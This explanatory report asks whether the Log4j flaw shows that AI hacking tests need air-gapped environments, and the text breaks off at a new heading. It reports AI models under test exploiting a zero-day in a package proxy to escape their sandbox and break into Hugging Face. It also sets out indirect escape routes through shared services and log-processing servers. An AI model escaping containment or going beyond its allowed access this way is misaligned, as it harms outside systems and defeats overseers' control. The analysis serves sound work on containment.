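# Does the Log4j vulnerability show that risky AI tests need air-gapped environments?

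## The question and the terms it uses

Before releasing an advanced AI model, developers test how well it can hack. The test puts a system that can attack other computers in a restricted network, and everyone outside depends on the restrictions holding. In July 2026, those restrictions failed at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Models being tested escaped through a piece of third-party software and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some security specialists responded that such tests belong in an air-gapped environment, which has no network link to the outside.

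An older case, Log4Shell, seems to support them. Log4Shell is a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in Log4j, a small component that programs use to record their activity. Log4j was part of a vast number of products, often without the knowledge of the people running them. *Log4shell*, an analysis of the flaw, reports that companies around the world scrambled for weeks to patch or shield their systems. The case suggests an argument for air-gapping, though the argument is less certain than it looks. If such an obscure component could expose so many networks, perhaps any component could, so a dangerous model should run only where no component connects to the outside.

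### Why developers switch the safeguards off

Many hacking tests take the form of a capture-the-flag challenge. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the set-up. The model receives a fictional scenario and is told that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. It has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag, using any method.

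Other tests isolate one skill. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real flaws in widely used software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the model gets the flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. A flag again serves as proof. A second AI agent then reads the whole attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

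Publicly sold models have safeguards against hacking. They are trained to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers detect and block others. If these safeguards stay on during a hacking test, a low score is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may have declined to use it. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI gives the same reason for running such tests without its production classifiers, and adds that the results help it decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

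"Safeguards off" covers a range of conditions. The Claude models in the tests that Anthropic reviewed lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, while OpenAI's models had a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks. In both cases the developer has removed something that would ordinarily stop an attack, so the test environment has to make up for it. Anthropic writes that its own practice "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." In this report, a *risky test* is a test of a model able to harm outsiders, typically a hacking test run with the model's safeguards off.

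### Why a sealed test machine still needs things from outside

Testers usually run risky AI tests in a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything else. The simplest sandbox would hold only the model's tools and its target. Many tests need more, because almost all modern software depends on other software.

A program normally needs software written by others, called its *dependencies*, to work. Those dependencies may have dependencies of their own, so a developer who picks one component can end up with dozens, most of them unfamiliar. Programmers get them from public registries on the internet as packages, which are ready-made bundles of code. A system's *software supply chain* is all this outside code and the services that deliver it.

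An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It programs in much the same way. If it wants to analyse a file and the right library is missing, it tries to install it. Before the incident, OpenAI set out to give its agents a usable computer, with a command line, Python, a browser and the ability to install packages. It intended some workloads to run with no internet or tools. Others needed limited browsing or package access, so the rules varied by workload.

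*Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining the code that agents run on developers' machines, describes network access as "essential but dangerous". Agents have legitimate reasons to contact package registries and documentation servers, but the same connection could carry stolen data to an attacker. The paper is describing everyday programming work, and hacking tests vary in how much network access they need. Anthropic reports that most of its own hacking tests run without an internet connection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model live internet access in one 2026 hacking test.

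### The test machine, the proxy and the internet

An *outbound connection* is any path by which a machine can send requests to systems outside its own network. A *package proxy* is an internal server that fetches software packages from the internet and passes them on, so a developer can install them on a test machine that has no outbound connection.

The test machine connects to the internet only through a proxy. When the model requests a package, the proxy delivers a stored copy, first fetching one from the public registry if it has none. OpenAI chose this arrangement partly for safety, to reduce direct contact with the internet, and partly because an internal copy is more reliable than a distant registry.

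The arrangement is safe as long as the proxy does only its one job. But the proxy is connected to both the test machine and the outside. If a flaw in its software lets the test machine make it send other kinds of requests, the model has an *indirect route*, a path to the outside that runs through a shared service even though the test machine has no direct connection. The unintended traffic travels over the proxy's two existing cables.

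The models got out in July in roughly this way. In the account it first published on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and said the only network access it permitted was for installing packages through a proxy. The models found a *zero-day* in that proxy, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Prompt patching is no defence against a zero-day because no patch exists. In its later report, OpenAI acknowledged that withholding direct internet access was not enough when shared services could provide "transitive" (indirect) paths.

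An *air gap* is a physical separation between a system and outside networks, with no network link of any kind. The official US definition, reproduced in *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, requires that the systems have no physical connection and that any logical connection between them not be automated, so that data crosses "only manually, under human control". Because the definition allows manual transfer, a model tested behind an air gap can still use software packages. Staff can carry in an *offline snapshot*, a fixed copy of the needed packages or web pages, and serve it inside without a live connection. The model cannot get anything that staff did not bring in.

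"Isolated" is a looser term than "air-gapped" and can mean much less, as OpenAI's first description of its test environment shows. There are several degrees of isolation between an open connection and an air gap, and people disagree about the July incident partly because they have different degrees in mind.

### Who asked for air gaps

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, the trade publication CRN reported reactions from the security industry in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026). The firmest of these came from Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity worldwide at the consulting firm Accenture. "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump," he said. Sidhu wanted testing to continue, but he said agents will look for weaknesses in one layer of containment to reach the next, so test environments have to be designed for agents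 that are trying to escape.

Andrew Scott, a security executive at the vendor Todyl, took a less firm position. He said developers should "definitely" consider stronger isolation, such as an air gap, and he wanted an industry-wide discussion of whether to slow down. A third person in the article, Chris Konrad of the technology company World Wide Technology, said such models need a safe place for testing, but he did not ask for an air gap. His company offers such a place.

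Both men work for firms that gain when customers worry about containment, since Accenture sells security services and Todyl sells security products. This is a reason to look at their argument more than their standing. In Alspach's article, they argue only that sandboxes are no longer good enough because the July sandbox failed. The article doesn't quote either man on whether a stricter sandbox, or the same one without its proxy, would have worked.

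Other specialists drew a milder lesson from the same events. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, held a panel on the breach and published its conclusions as *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*. One panellist, Ciaran Martin, saw a failure of testing and containment that pointed to fixable engineering and governance problems. The published advice covers segmenting networks and detecting intruders early, but does not mention air gaps. However, the advice is mostly for companies that might be attacked and only in passing for laboratories that run the tests, so the omission is weak evidence that the panel thought air gaps unnecessary.

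### The argument in four premises

Sidhu and Scott reasoned from the OpenAI incident, and their article does not mention Log4j. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing dependencies, treats the breach as a software supply chain problem in *The Hugging Face Incident Changes the Vulnerability Equation*. Its field technology chief, Ilkka Turunen, notes there that third-party dependencies are often the easiest way into a program. The piece recommends finding and fixing weak components early, and mentions neither Log4j nor air gaps.

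So one set of people has the conclusion, another has something like the opening premises, and no published text seems to join them by way of Log4j. The argument below is a reconstruction, worded so that each step can be accepted or rejected separately:

1. Widely used third-party software can hold serious flaws unknown to its users.
2. If such software is reachable from the test and can itself reach outside, a flaw in it can join the two.
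3. The models under test can find and use such flaws.
4. Nothing short of an air gap lowers the risk enough.

Therefore, risky tests need an air gap.

Log4j bears on premise 1, which requires only that such flaws can exist. A single clear case would establish that. How common the flaws are becomes important later, when someone has to judge how much risk a particular proxy adds.

Premise 2 has two conditions. A flawed program can help the model only if the test machine can reach the program and the program can send data out. A package proxy meets both conditions by design, so it is an obvious place to look for flaws. A logging library is a less obvious place, because it might sit inside a shared server that nobody thinks of as a gateway and give that server a weakness its operators have no reason to suspect.

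There is now direct evidence for premise 3. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120, with a two-hour limit per task and the target's standard defences turned off. Turning the defences on cut the success rates substantially, but not to zero. The earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had solved only 15 and 54 tasks, respectively.

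These scores support only half of premise 3, because *ExploitGym* gives the model a known flaw to exploit, and the premise also requires that models can find flaws. In the July incident, OpenAI's models, including an internal research model more capable than any it had released, found a flaw in the proxy that the proxy's maker did not know about and used it to get out. Premise 3 is a claim about what models can do, so one such case is enough to make it hard to dispute.

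Premises 1 to 3 describe how an escape could happen. Premise 4 is the claim that nothing weaker than an air gap is enough, which assumes some standard for how likely and how harmful an escape may be, given what the test is worth. Someone could accept the first three premises and still think that a closely monitored proxy with a very short list of permitted destinations lowers the risk enough, or that certain tests should not run at all. The conclusion makes an air gap necessary for a risky test but leaves open whether it would be sufficient.

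The Log4j case is also awkward evidence for premise 4. *Log4shell* concludes that restricting outbound connections, a measure well short of an air gap, would have protected organizations effectively while the patches were still changing. That finding may not apply to risky tests, because those organizations were defending against outside attackers, whereas a risky test starts with the attacker already inside.

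## What happened with Log4j

The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US Department of Homeland Security created the Board in February 2022 to study major security incidents, and Log4j was its first case. The Board contacted nearly 80 organizations and individuals, but it had no power to compel answers, so it relied on any interviews and written answers they chose to give. *CSRB Review*, the Board's two-page summary of the findings, calls the flaw "one of the most serious software vulnerabilities in history." The full report gives a more mixed picture, describing an enormous clean-up but surprisingly little confirmed damage.

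### What Log4j does and what went wrong

Most programs keep a log, a running record of what they do. An entry might note that a page failed to load or that someone typed a wrong password. Administrators read logs to trace faults and break-ins. Most developers use a logging library, a ready-made component that takes text from the program and stores it, instead of writing this code themselves. Log4j is a logging library for programs written in Java, a language common in business software. It dates from 1999 and is free. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit.

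Outsiders supply much of the text in an organization's logs, because programs record what visitors type and what their browsers send. This does no harm if the library only stores the text, but when a message contained a certain kind of reference, version 2 of Log4j looked it up and put the result into the entry. In July 2013 a member of the open source community submitted code for a new type of lookup that could retrieve data from other servers. The project team accepted the code that month, and it reached general release in 2014. Google (2021), analyzing the flaw's spread, noted that many versions had the feature switched on by default.

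The new lookup did not properly check where a reference pointed. An attacker who could get text into a log could make Log4j fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker needed no password, and no user had to click on anything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

The feature had been in general release for seven years before anyone reported the problem to Apache. There had been warnings about the Java technology behind it, including a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference in which two researchers showed how attackers could use such lookups to run code of their choice. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review in 2013, by someone who understood the security implications, could have found the flaw. The volunteers had no resources for such a review. Apache's developers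 told the Board that automated security testing would have missed the flaw, but an extensive manual audit might have caught it.

### From private report to public race

On November 24, 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba emailed Apache a description and working demonstration of the flaw. Apache set out to repair it quickly, judging that Log4j had so many users that it would be impractical to keep the flaw secret until everyone was ready. Apache also develops its software in the open, so anyone could see the fix being developed. Developers were reviewing code for the fix by November 29, added it to the project on December 5 and tagged a test version on December 6. Apache did not publish a security warning at that point.

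On December 9 the Alibaba engineer wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. BoundaryX, a security company in China, had posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working attack, along with an analysis of the December 6 test version. The Board therefore thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw by studying the repair, though it could not confirm this. Reports of attacks were also appearing on Twitter. Apache brought its official release forward and published it on December 10.

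By then, Apache had known about the flaw for 16 days. The Board searched classified and public information for signs that anyone had exploited it in that time. It found one case, which began on December 1 and lasted two days. The company that observed it thought it looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Board found no other cases before December 9.

The attempts came quickly after that date. One technology company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable systems less than two hours after publication. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempts per second. Some of this activity came from security researchers and vendors looking for vulnerable machines, and defenders had trouble telling them apart from attackers.

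The publicity led other researchers to examine Log4j's code, and they found more flaws, which the December 10 release had not fixed.

| Made public | Flaw | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2021 | Log4Shell: attackers could run code | Version 2.15.0 |
| December 14 | A second flaw that let attackers run code | Version 2.16.0 |
| December 14 | A flaw in the older Log4j 1.2 that let attackers run code | Move to Log4j 2 |
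| December 18 | A flaw that could put a program out of service | Version 2.17.0 |
| December 28 | A flaw that let attackers run code by way of the logging configuration file | Version 2.17.1 |

An organization that kept up with every release therefore upgraded four times in under three weeks, the last time between Christmas and New Year. The Board reported "patching fatigue" among defenders, who also had to sort through many bulletins to learn which version was currently safe. On December 17, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to deal with the Log4j flaws within two weeks.

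### Why owners could not find it

Organizations had to find Log4j before they could upgrade it. They usually have some record of the products they have bought, but rarely of the components inside them. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and vendors had built those packages into products. Apache could not tell anyone where to look because, like most open source projects, it does not track who uses its software. Common scanning tools had difficulty detecting copies inside other components. Many organizations had to wait for their vendors, who first had to search their own products.

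On December 16, 2021, Google counted 35,863 open source packages in Maven Central, the main public registry for Java, that had at least one version that depended on the affected code. That was more than 8% of the registry. Google later lowered the figure to just over 17,000, about 4%, because the first count had included two Log4j packages and the official description of the flaw now made clear that it affected only one of them, log4j-core. Even 4% is unusually high, since the average security advisory for Maven Central affects 2% of packages and the median advisory less than 0.1%.

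Most of these packages did not use Log4j directly. Suppose a company buys a reporting tool that uses a charting library, which uses a networking library, which uses Log4j. The company never chose Log4j, and the people who made the reporting tool may not have known it was there. In Google's original, larger count, around 7,000 packages depended on the affected code directly. In more than 80% of the packages, the flaw was more than one level down. In a majority it was five levels down, and in a few it was as many as nine.

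This depth also slowed the repairs. Once Apache had fixed Log4j, the maintainers of the networking library in the example had to adopt the new version and publish their own release. Then the charting library's maintainers had to do the same, and so on up the chain. The delays were worse because Java packages commonly name one exact version of each dependency, so a fix does not spread until somebody changes the version number. In npm, the main registry for JavaScript, developers often accept a range of versions, so the next build can pick up a fix automatically. Google noted that new problems can arrive the same way.

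Maintainers fixed 4,620 packages, about 13% of those originally affected, in less than a week. Google considered this a massive effort, but it expected the full clean-up of Log4j to take years because it found that maintainers had fixed only 48% of the Maven packages affected by earlier critical flaws.

Google's numbers cover published open source packages. They omit programs that companies distribute directly, and they do not show how many machines an attacker could reach. The Board referred to hundreds of millions of potentially affected devices, but nobody had an exact count.

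A *software bill of materials* lists the components in a product, so it should have helped organizations search for Log4j. The Board spoke to groups representing organizations that already used these lists, and none reported having found a vulnerable copy of Log4j with one. The lists described components inconsistently and often lacked version numbers. The organizations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act. The Board found that few could respond this way, or as fast as the situation required.

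### Machines that did not face the internet

Cloudflare warned early on that machines closed to the public were also in danger. An attacker had to get text into a log, but the text could arrive indirectly because organizations pass data from one system to another. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the attacker's text is in the short label with which a browser identifies itself to a website. A public web server might record this label safely, perhaps because it is not written in Java, and then pass it to an internal system that indexes or analyses data. If that system runs on Java and logs the label with Log4j, the attacker's text has reached the vulnerable component.

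In this example, the attacker never connects to the internal machine. The organization's own software delivers the text during normal work, and the text may pass through several systems before one logs it. A company that patched only its public servers could therefore remain exposed.

The internal machine then had to send a request out to fetch the attacker's code. Filtering outbound traffic could block that request, and the *Log4shell* analysis rated this measure as effective. It was among the stopgaps that security engineers described to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Engineers also removed or disabled the faulty part of Log4j, blocked suspicious incoming requests, or took affected machines off the network until they could upgrade them. The Board considered such measures helpful in the short term. But they did not correct the underlying problem, later guidance superseded some of them, and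 taking machines out of service disrupted the work those machines did.

### The cost of the clean-up and the known harm

One federal cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the flaw, or more than 16 years of work for one person at about 2,000 hours a year. The Board published no total for the government or the economy. It found that the effort, which lasted weeks or months in many places, delayed other important work, including fixing other flaws. It also worried that exhausted security staff would leave the profession.

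The Board had also expected to find serious damage. When it finished its review in July 2022, it knew of no significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure. It was somewhat surprised that attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts had predicted. US intelligence agencies told the Board that their analysis did not contradict its account.

The Board itself made clear that this finding is weaker than it sounds. No authoritative source tracked how often attackers succeeded. Many organizations did not collect information about Log4j attacks, and those that did mostly did not have to share it. There was also harm that the Board did not class as significant. One security company told the Board about several ransomware incidents between January and March 2022 that used the flaw. Others had seen criminals exploit the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining software, and state-backed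 groups exploit it too. The Board's evidence shows that no disaster had come to light by mid-2022, but it cannot establish how many smaller intrusions there were.

Counting attacks is still difficult because vulnerability checks can be tagged as exploitation. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, covers the week of August 17 in its weekly bulletin *At The Edge Clear* (2026). About three fifths of the traffic it had tagged as Log4Shell exploitation came from a single range of addresses belonging to a commercial service that checks for vulnerabilities. Counting all the tagged traffic as attacks would have given a total more than double the traffic from everyone else.

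### An intrusion at a federal agency

CISA (2022) announced a confirmed case on November 16, 2022, four months after the Board's report. Hackers had used Log4Shell to break into the network of a federal civilian agency, which CISA did not name. In *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester*, CISA and the FBI judged that the Iranian government had sponsored the attackers. "APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled group that stays inside a network for a long time.

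The attackers got in in February 2022 through an unpatched server running VMware Horizon, a product that lets staff use their work desktops remotely. VMware had released updates for Log4Shell in December 2021, and CISA's two-week deadline for civilian agencies had passed around the end of that month. The attackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency, moved to the server that manages accounts across the network, stole login credentials and set up ways to keep their access.

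CISA first suspected a compromise in April, when it reviewed past data from a system that monitors traffic on civilian agencies' networks. It saw the agency's network exchanging data with an address already known for Log4Shell attacks. A CISA team then worked on site from mid-June to mid-July, so it was probably still there on July 11, when the Board's report came out. About two months passed between the break-in and the first suspicion, and another seven before the compromise was made public. CISA and the FBI advised every organization that had been slow to update its VMware systems to assume that attackers had already broken in.

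### Five years on

The Board called the flaw endemic and predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in systems for "perhaps a decade or longer". The figures available halfway through that decade fit the prediction.

According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, developers downloaded Log4j from Maven Central nearly 300 million times in 2025. About 13% of those downloads, some 40 million, were of versions that contained Log4Shell, although safe versions had been available for almost four years. In the ten countries with the most developers, the vulnerable share ranged from 8% to 29%.

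Sonatype's newest figures are slightly better. Woollacott (2026), in *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable*, reports that 2.49 million of almost 24.3 million recent downloads, or 10.3%, were vulnerable. The share was nearly 12% for 2026 as a whole, down from more than 99% in December 2021. The great majority of downloads have moved to safe versions, but the rest are changing very slowly.

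Neglect is part of the explanation. Sonatype describes developers who add a dependency and never look at it again as long as the program works, and dependencies that arrive inside other packages with no one clearly responsible for them. Sonatype has a commercial interest in stressing the problem, but its evidence goes beyond Log4j. Across open source software, about 95% of the vulnerable components that developers downloaded already had a safer version.

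Downloads are an imperfect measure of danger, because an automated system may download the same old version every time it builds a program, and the program may never run anywhere that an attacker can reach. IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites more direct data from Contrast Security, which monitors applications as they run. In late 2024, Contrast Security found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of Java applications. That figure also comes from a security vendor, but it is close to Sonatype's despite the different method.

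### The disputed report of August 2026

On August 24, 2026, a security researcher reported what looked like another very serious flaw in Log4j, but Apache reviewed the report, closed it and disputed that this was a flaw in Log4j. The researcher said that an attacker could run code without logging in, and that versions up to 2.26.1 were affected, years after the original repairs. The comparison with Log4Shell attracted a lot of attention.

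The dispute concerns a feature that most users never use. A Java program can pack up an object, such as a log entry, and send it to another program, which unpacks and rebuilds it. Developers have long known that unpacking objects from an untrusted sender is dangerous, because a malicious object can make the receiving program run code. In 2017 Log4j gained a filter that restricts which kinds of object a program may rebuild from incoming log entries. The researcher had found a way to get a forbidden object past this filter.

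*Not another Log4Shell*, by the software company Elastic, shows that the technique works by reproducing the bypass on the official 2.26.1 release. To run commands, Elastic's researchers also needed two things that Log4j does not supply, including a program that still unpacks log entries in this way. *New research raises questions around Log4j 2 LogEvent deserialization* (2026), by the security company Field Effect, explains why few users meet that condition. Most organizations write their logs to files or databases, or forward them to monitoring systems, as plain text. This process does not rebuild objects, so the technique does not apply to them.

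Apache says the fault lies with any application that accepts packed objects from senders it cannot trust. The researcher's view also has some basis, since the filter is part of Log4j and exists to make this practice safer. Sonatype's *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks* treats the episode as an example of the gap between what is technically possible and what puts real systems at risk (RCE, or remote code execution, is the ability to run code on someone else's machine). Whoever is right, the new technique is very different in practice from Log4Shell in 2021. Log4Shell needed only a piece of text that an ordinary program would log, while the new technique needs an application with an uncommon design that is also open to an attacker. Field Effect advised organizations to check whether they run any such applications and, if so, restrict who can send data to them.

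## What the Log4j case proves about software dependencies

The argument's first premise is that widely used third-party software can contain serious flaws that its users don't know about. One case is enough to establish this, and Log4j is a clear one, because the flaw was in this popular library for more than eight years.

The argument for air gaps also depends on how likely it is that one of the particular components near a laboratory's test machine hides a flaw the model could use. One case cannot establish that likelihood, and Log4j was an extreme case. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that a flaw of this kind can create a "once-in-a-generation security event". A critic might conclude that Log4j is a poor guide to the risk from an ordinary package proxy.

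But the Board was describing a rare kind of flaw, one that was easy to exploit, gave attackers broad control and sat in software that almost everyone ran. Log4j's popularity made the flaw a worldwide crisis, but a single laboratory is in just as much trouble if it relies on a proxy that only two hundred companies use and that proxy has a similar flaw. Many flaws that would never make the news therefore matter for a risky test.

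### Accidents and sabotage

Heartbleed, made public in April 2014, is the best-known earlier case. It was a programming mistake in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. As *Log4shell* explains, an attacker could send a server a malformed request and get back just under 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which might contain passwords or private keys. The mistake had been in released versions for about two years.

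The flaw in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, was deliberate. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer, then hid a backdoor in a February 2024 release. The backdoor would have let its author take control of many machines that accept remote logins. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it about five weeks later, after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test and early-release versions of Linux.

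Attackers can also plant code in many packages at once with a worm, a program that spreads by itself. In May 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes (VentureBeat, 2026). It had hijacked the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, so the packages carried valid provenance, the signed record of where and how each was built. A security company detected the attack within 20 minutes. The worm still reached two OpenAI employees' computers and stole some credentials from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

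A related worm, ChainDrop, followed in August and compromised more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installs a month. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, traces it to one maintainer's hijacked account. Microsoft found that the packages belonged to several unrelated publishers. The worm used stolen credentials to move from one maintainer to the next.

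Accidental flaws such as Log4Shell and Heartbleed are better precedents for the air-gap argument than planted ones, because anyone who finds an accidental flaw can use it. Someone who plants a backdoor usually builds it for private use. The XZ backdoor accepted only commands signed with its author's secret key, so a model that discovered it in a test network could not have used it. The worms sent stolen credentials to their own operators, which is a serious threat to a laboratory but does not in itself give the model a way out.

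Planted code and accidental mistakes also need different remedies. Planted code is often discovered quickly, so a rule against installing packages until they are a few days old blocks much of it, but the rule doesn't help against a mistake that has been in the code for years. OpenAI was introducing such a rule, among other controls, when the May worm struck. It says the new settings would have prevented the malicious download, but the two computers did not have them yet.

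### How common the flaws are

The best recent evidence on hidden flaws comes from AI searches for them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes scanning more than 1,000 open source projects with Claude Mythos Preview. By May 2026, the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 (62%) at that severity. If the unchecked reports are confirmed at the same rate, the projects contained almost 3,900 such flaws, a little under four per project.

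By early November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of fixes for only 629. These totals are less reliable than the May figures because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "valid" includes duplicates and findings that maintainers do not intend to fix, some of which are in code that attackers can rarely reach.

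The average also hides large differences between projects. Mythos's first scan of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a wide range of products, produced five findings. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, only one was a security flaw, and its severity was low. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that the team adds checks and tests whenever it reads about a spectacular failure elsewhere.

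Careful maintenance seems to help, but fame and scrutiny do not guarantee safety. Anthropic's public list includes a critical flaw in OpenSSL, twelve years after Heartbleed made it one of the most closely watched libraries. The list also includes high-severity flaws in two third-party programs used to build sandboxes: nginx, a web server that often serves as a proxy, and Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines to isolate programs from one another.

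Software dependencies often contain known flaws, but many of those flaws can't be exploited in the programs that include them. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of software for the construction industry, found publicly known flaws in the dependencies of 80% of the projects it managed to scan. However, a program can include a flawed library and never run the flawed part. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) examined 3,831 Python packages that required a flawed version of another package and found that only 312 of them, or 8%, could reach the flaw from their own code.

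A model in a test environment faces a stricter condition because it needs a flaw that it can trigger from the test machine and that gives it access to the outside. These counts don't measure how often such flaws occur, so any estimate of their frequency is a guess.

### A sum with a hundred components

The risk grows with the number of components reachable from the test machine. Suppose, as a guess, that there are 100 and that each has a 0.5% chance of hiding a usable flaw. The chance that none of them has one is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one does is about 39%. In general, with *n* components and a chance *p* for each, the chance of at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

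| Reachable components | Chance of at least one usable flaw, at 0.5% each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |

Removing 90 of the 100 components reduces the risk from 39% to about 5%. Removing the last one reduces it by only half a percentage point. The calculation therefore strongly supports cutting down what the test machine can reach, but gives much weaker support for going from one component to none. Whether the final 0.5% is tolerable depends on how much damage an escape could do, which the calculation does not cover.

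It also assumes that all components are equally risky. Ten components with a 5% risk each carry about the same total risk as a hundred with 0.5% each, so one neglected program could add more risk than several programs maintained as well as curl. A laboratory that only counts its components may remove the wrong ones.

The 39% figure also assumes that flaws occur independently, and Log4j shows how that assumption can fail. Suppose all 100 components contained the same library and had no other weakness. The chance of a flaw would then be 0.5% instead of 39%, but a flaw would make all 100 fail together. This is a *common-cause failure*, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. It does the most harm where a laboratory relies on one safeguard to hold when another fails.

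The sum also assumes that any single flaw is enough for an escape. A model that has to get through two barriers in succession needs a usable flaw in each, so the risk is lower unless the barriers share a weakness.

The 0.5% depends on who is looking for flaws. Log4Shell posed little practical danger for its first eight years, apparently because nobody knew about it. A more capable model, or the same model with more time, is more likely to find a usable flaw in the same software.

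The components are also hard to count. A package proxy is one box on a network diagram, but it contains a web server, an encryption library, a logging library and whatever those depend on. In most of the packages that Google found to be affected by Log4Shell, the flaw was several levels down. The risk calculation should count every component inside the proxy that handles anything the model sends, so a laboratory that replaces a hundred services with one proxy has not reduced its risk from 39% to 0.5%. The operator may not know how many such components there are.

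### Why Log4Shell needed a way out

Premise 2 is that a flaw in software can connect a test to the outside if the test can reach the software and the software can reach the outside. Log4j is useful evidence on both conditions.

The Log4j case shows that attackers can reach a vulnerable system without connecting to it directly. Their text could pass through several systems before one of them logged it. *Log4shell* extends this point to security tools. A monitoring system that used Log4j to record suspicious traffic could be compromised by that traffic. The attack could also take effect long after the text was sent. If a program processed the day's transactions in one batch, the flaw would be triggered only when the batch ran.

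This matters for AI tests because testers record what the model does. If a server outside the sandbox processes those records, the model can get text to that server even if it cannot connect to the server directly. A diagram of allowed network connections would not show this path.

The second condition is that the flawed software can make outside connections. In a Log4Shell attack, the vulnerable system normally had to contact the attacker's server before the attacker could do more than crash the system. *Log4shell*, which three researchers at Clemson University presented at a workshop of the NDSS security symposium in April 2022, tested what happens when that connection is unavailable.

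The researchers built a small network with a victim server, an attacker's server and a firewall between them. The victim ran a simple program that used a vulnerable version of Log4j to log whatever it received. One attack tried to make the victim run the attacker's code. The other tried to make it reveal information, in this case its version of Java. The researchers tried each attack on an unprotected victim, then with each of three protections in turn: a setting that turned off the faulty feature, removal of the faulty part of the library, and a block on new outbound connections.

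Both attacks succeeded against the unprotected victim. Each of the three protections stopped both attacks at the same point. The victim received the malicious text but never contacted the attacker's server, so it leaked no data and received no code to run. The program kept working normally under all three protections.

The outbound block works even before anyone knows of the flaw, because it doesn't have to recognise an attack. Many companies in December 2021 relied on filters for incoming traffic, which do have to recognise an attack, and attackers could disguise this one in a nearly endless number of ways. A company that already blocked outbound connections from its servers on December 1 was protected more than a week before the first patch came out.

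The experiment has limits, some of which the researchers point out. Their program used Log4j in the most basic way. The setting that turned off the faulty feature passed the test perfectly, but it had already fallen out of favour as a remedy because an unusual configuration file could override it. Passing this test therefore doesn't guarantee protection in practice. The case for blocking outbound connections is stronger because it rests on how the attacks work. Neither attack can finish without a connection to the attacker, however the program is configured.

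A more important limit is that the researchers blocked every new outbound connection, and few working servers could run that way. For real use, they recommend allowing connections only to databases, update servers and other trusted machines, but they did not test this setup. An update server does much the same job as a package proxy, so allowing connections to one might give a model a way to escape.

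Outbound blocks also don't stop attacks on flaws that need no new outbound connection. One of the later Log4j flaws let attackers crash a program with text alone. Heartbleed leaked memory in the server's reply to the attacker's request. In 2017 attackers used a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for Java web applications, to steal the personal data of about 143 million customers of the credit bureau Equifax. They could put their commands in the request itself, so the server could run them without fetching anything.

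The Clemson result supports the idea that closing routes to the outside is a sound defence against unknown flaws, but it does not show that an air gap is needed. The researchers closed the route with a firewall rule and left the victim on the network. That rule stopped every attack, so an air gap could not have done better in this experiment. Anyone who cites Log4j as a reason for an air gap has to explain why the cheaper firewall rule would not be enough for a model test.

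### An attacker who starts inside

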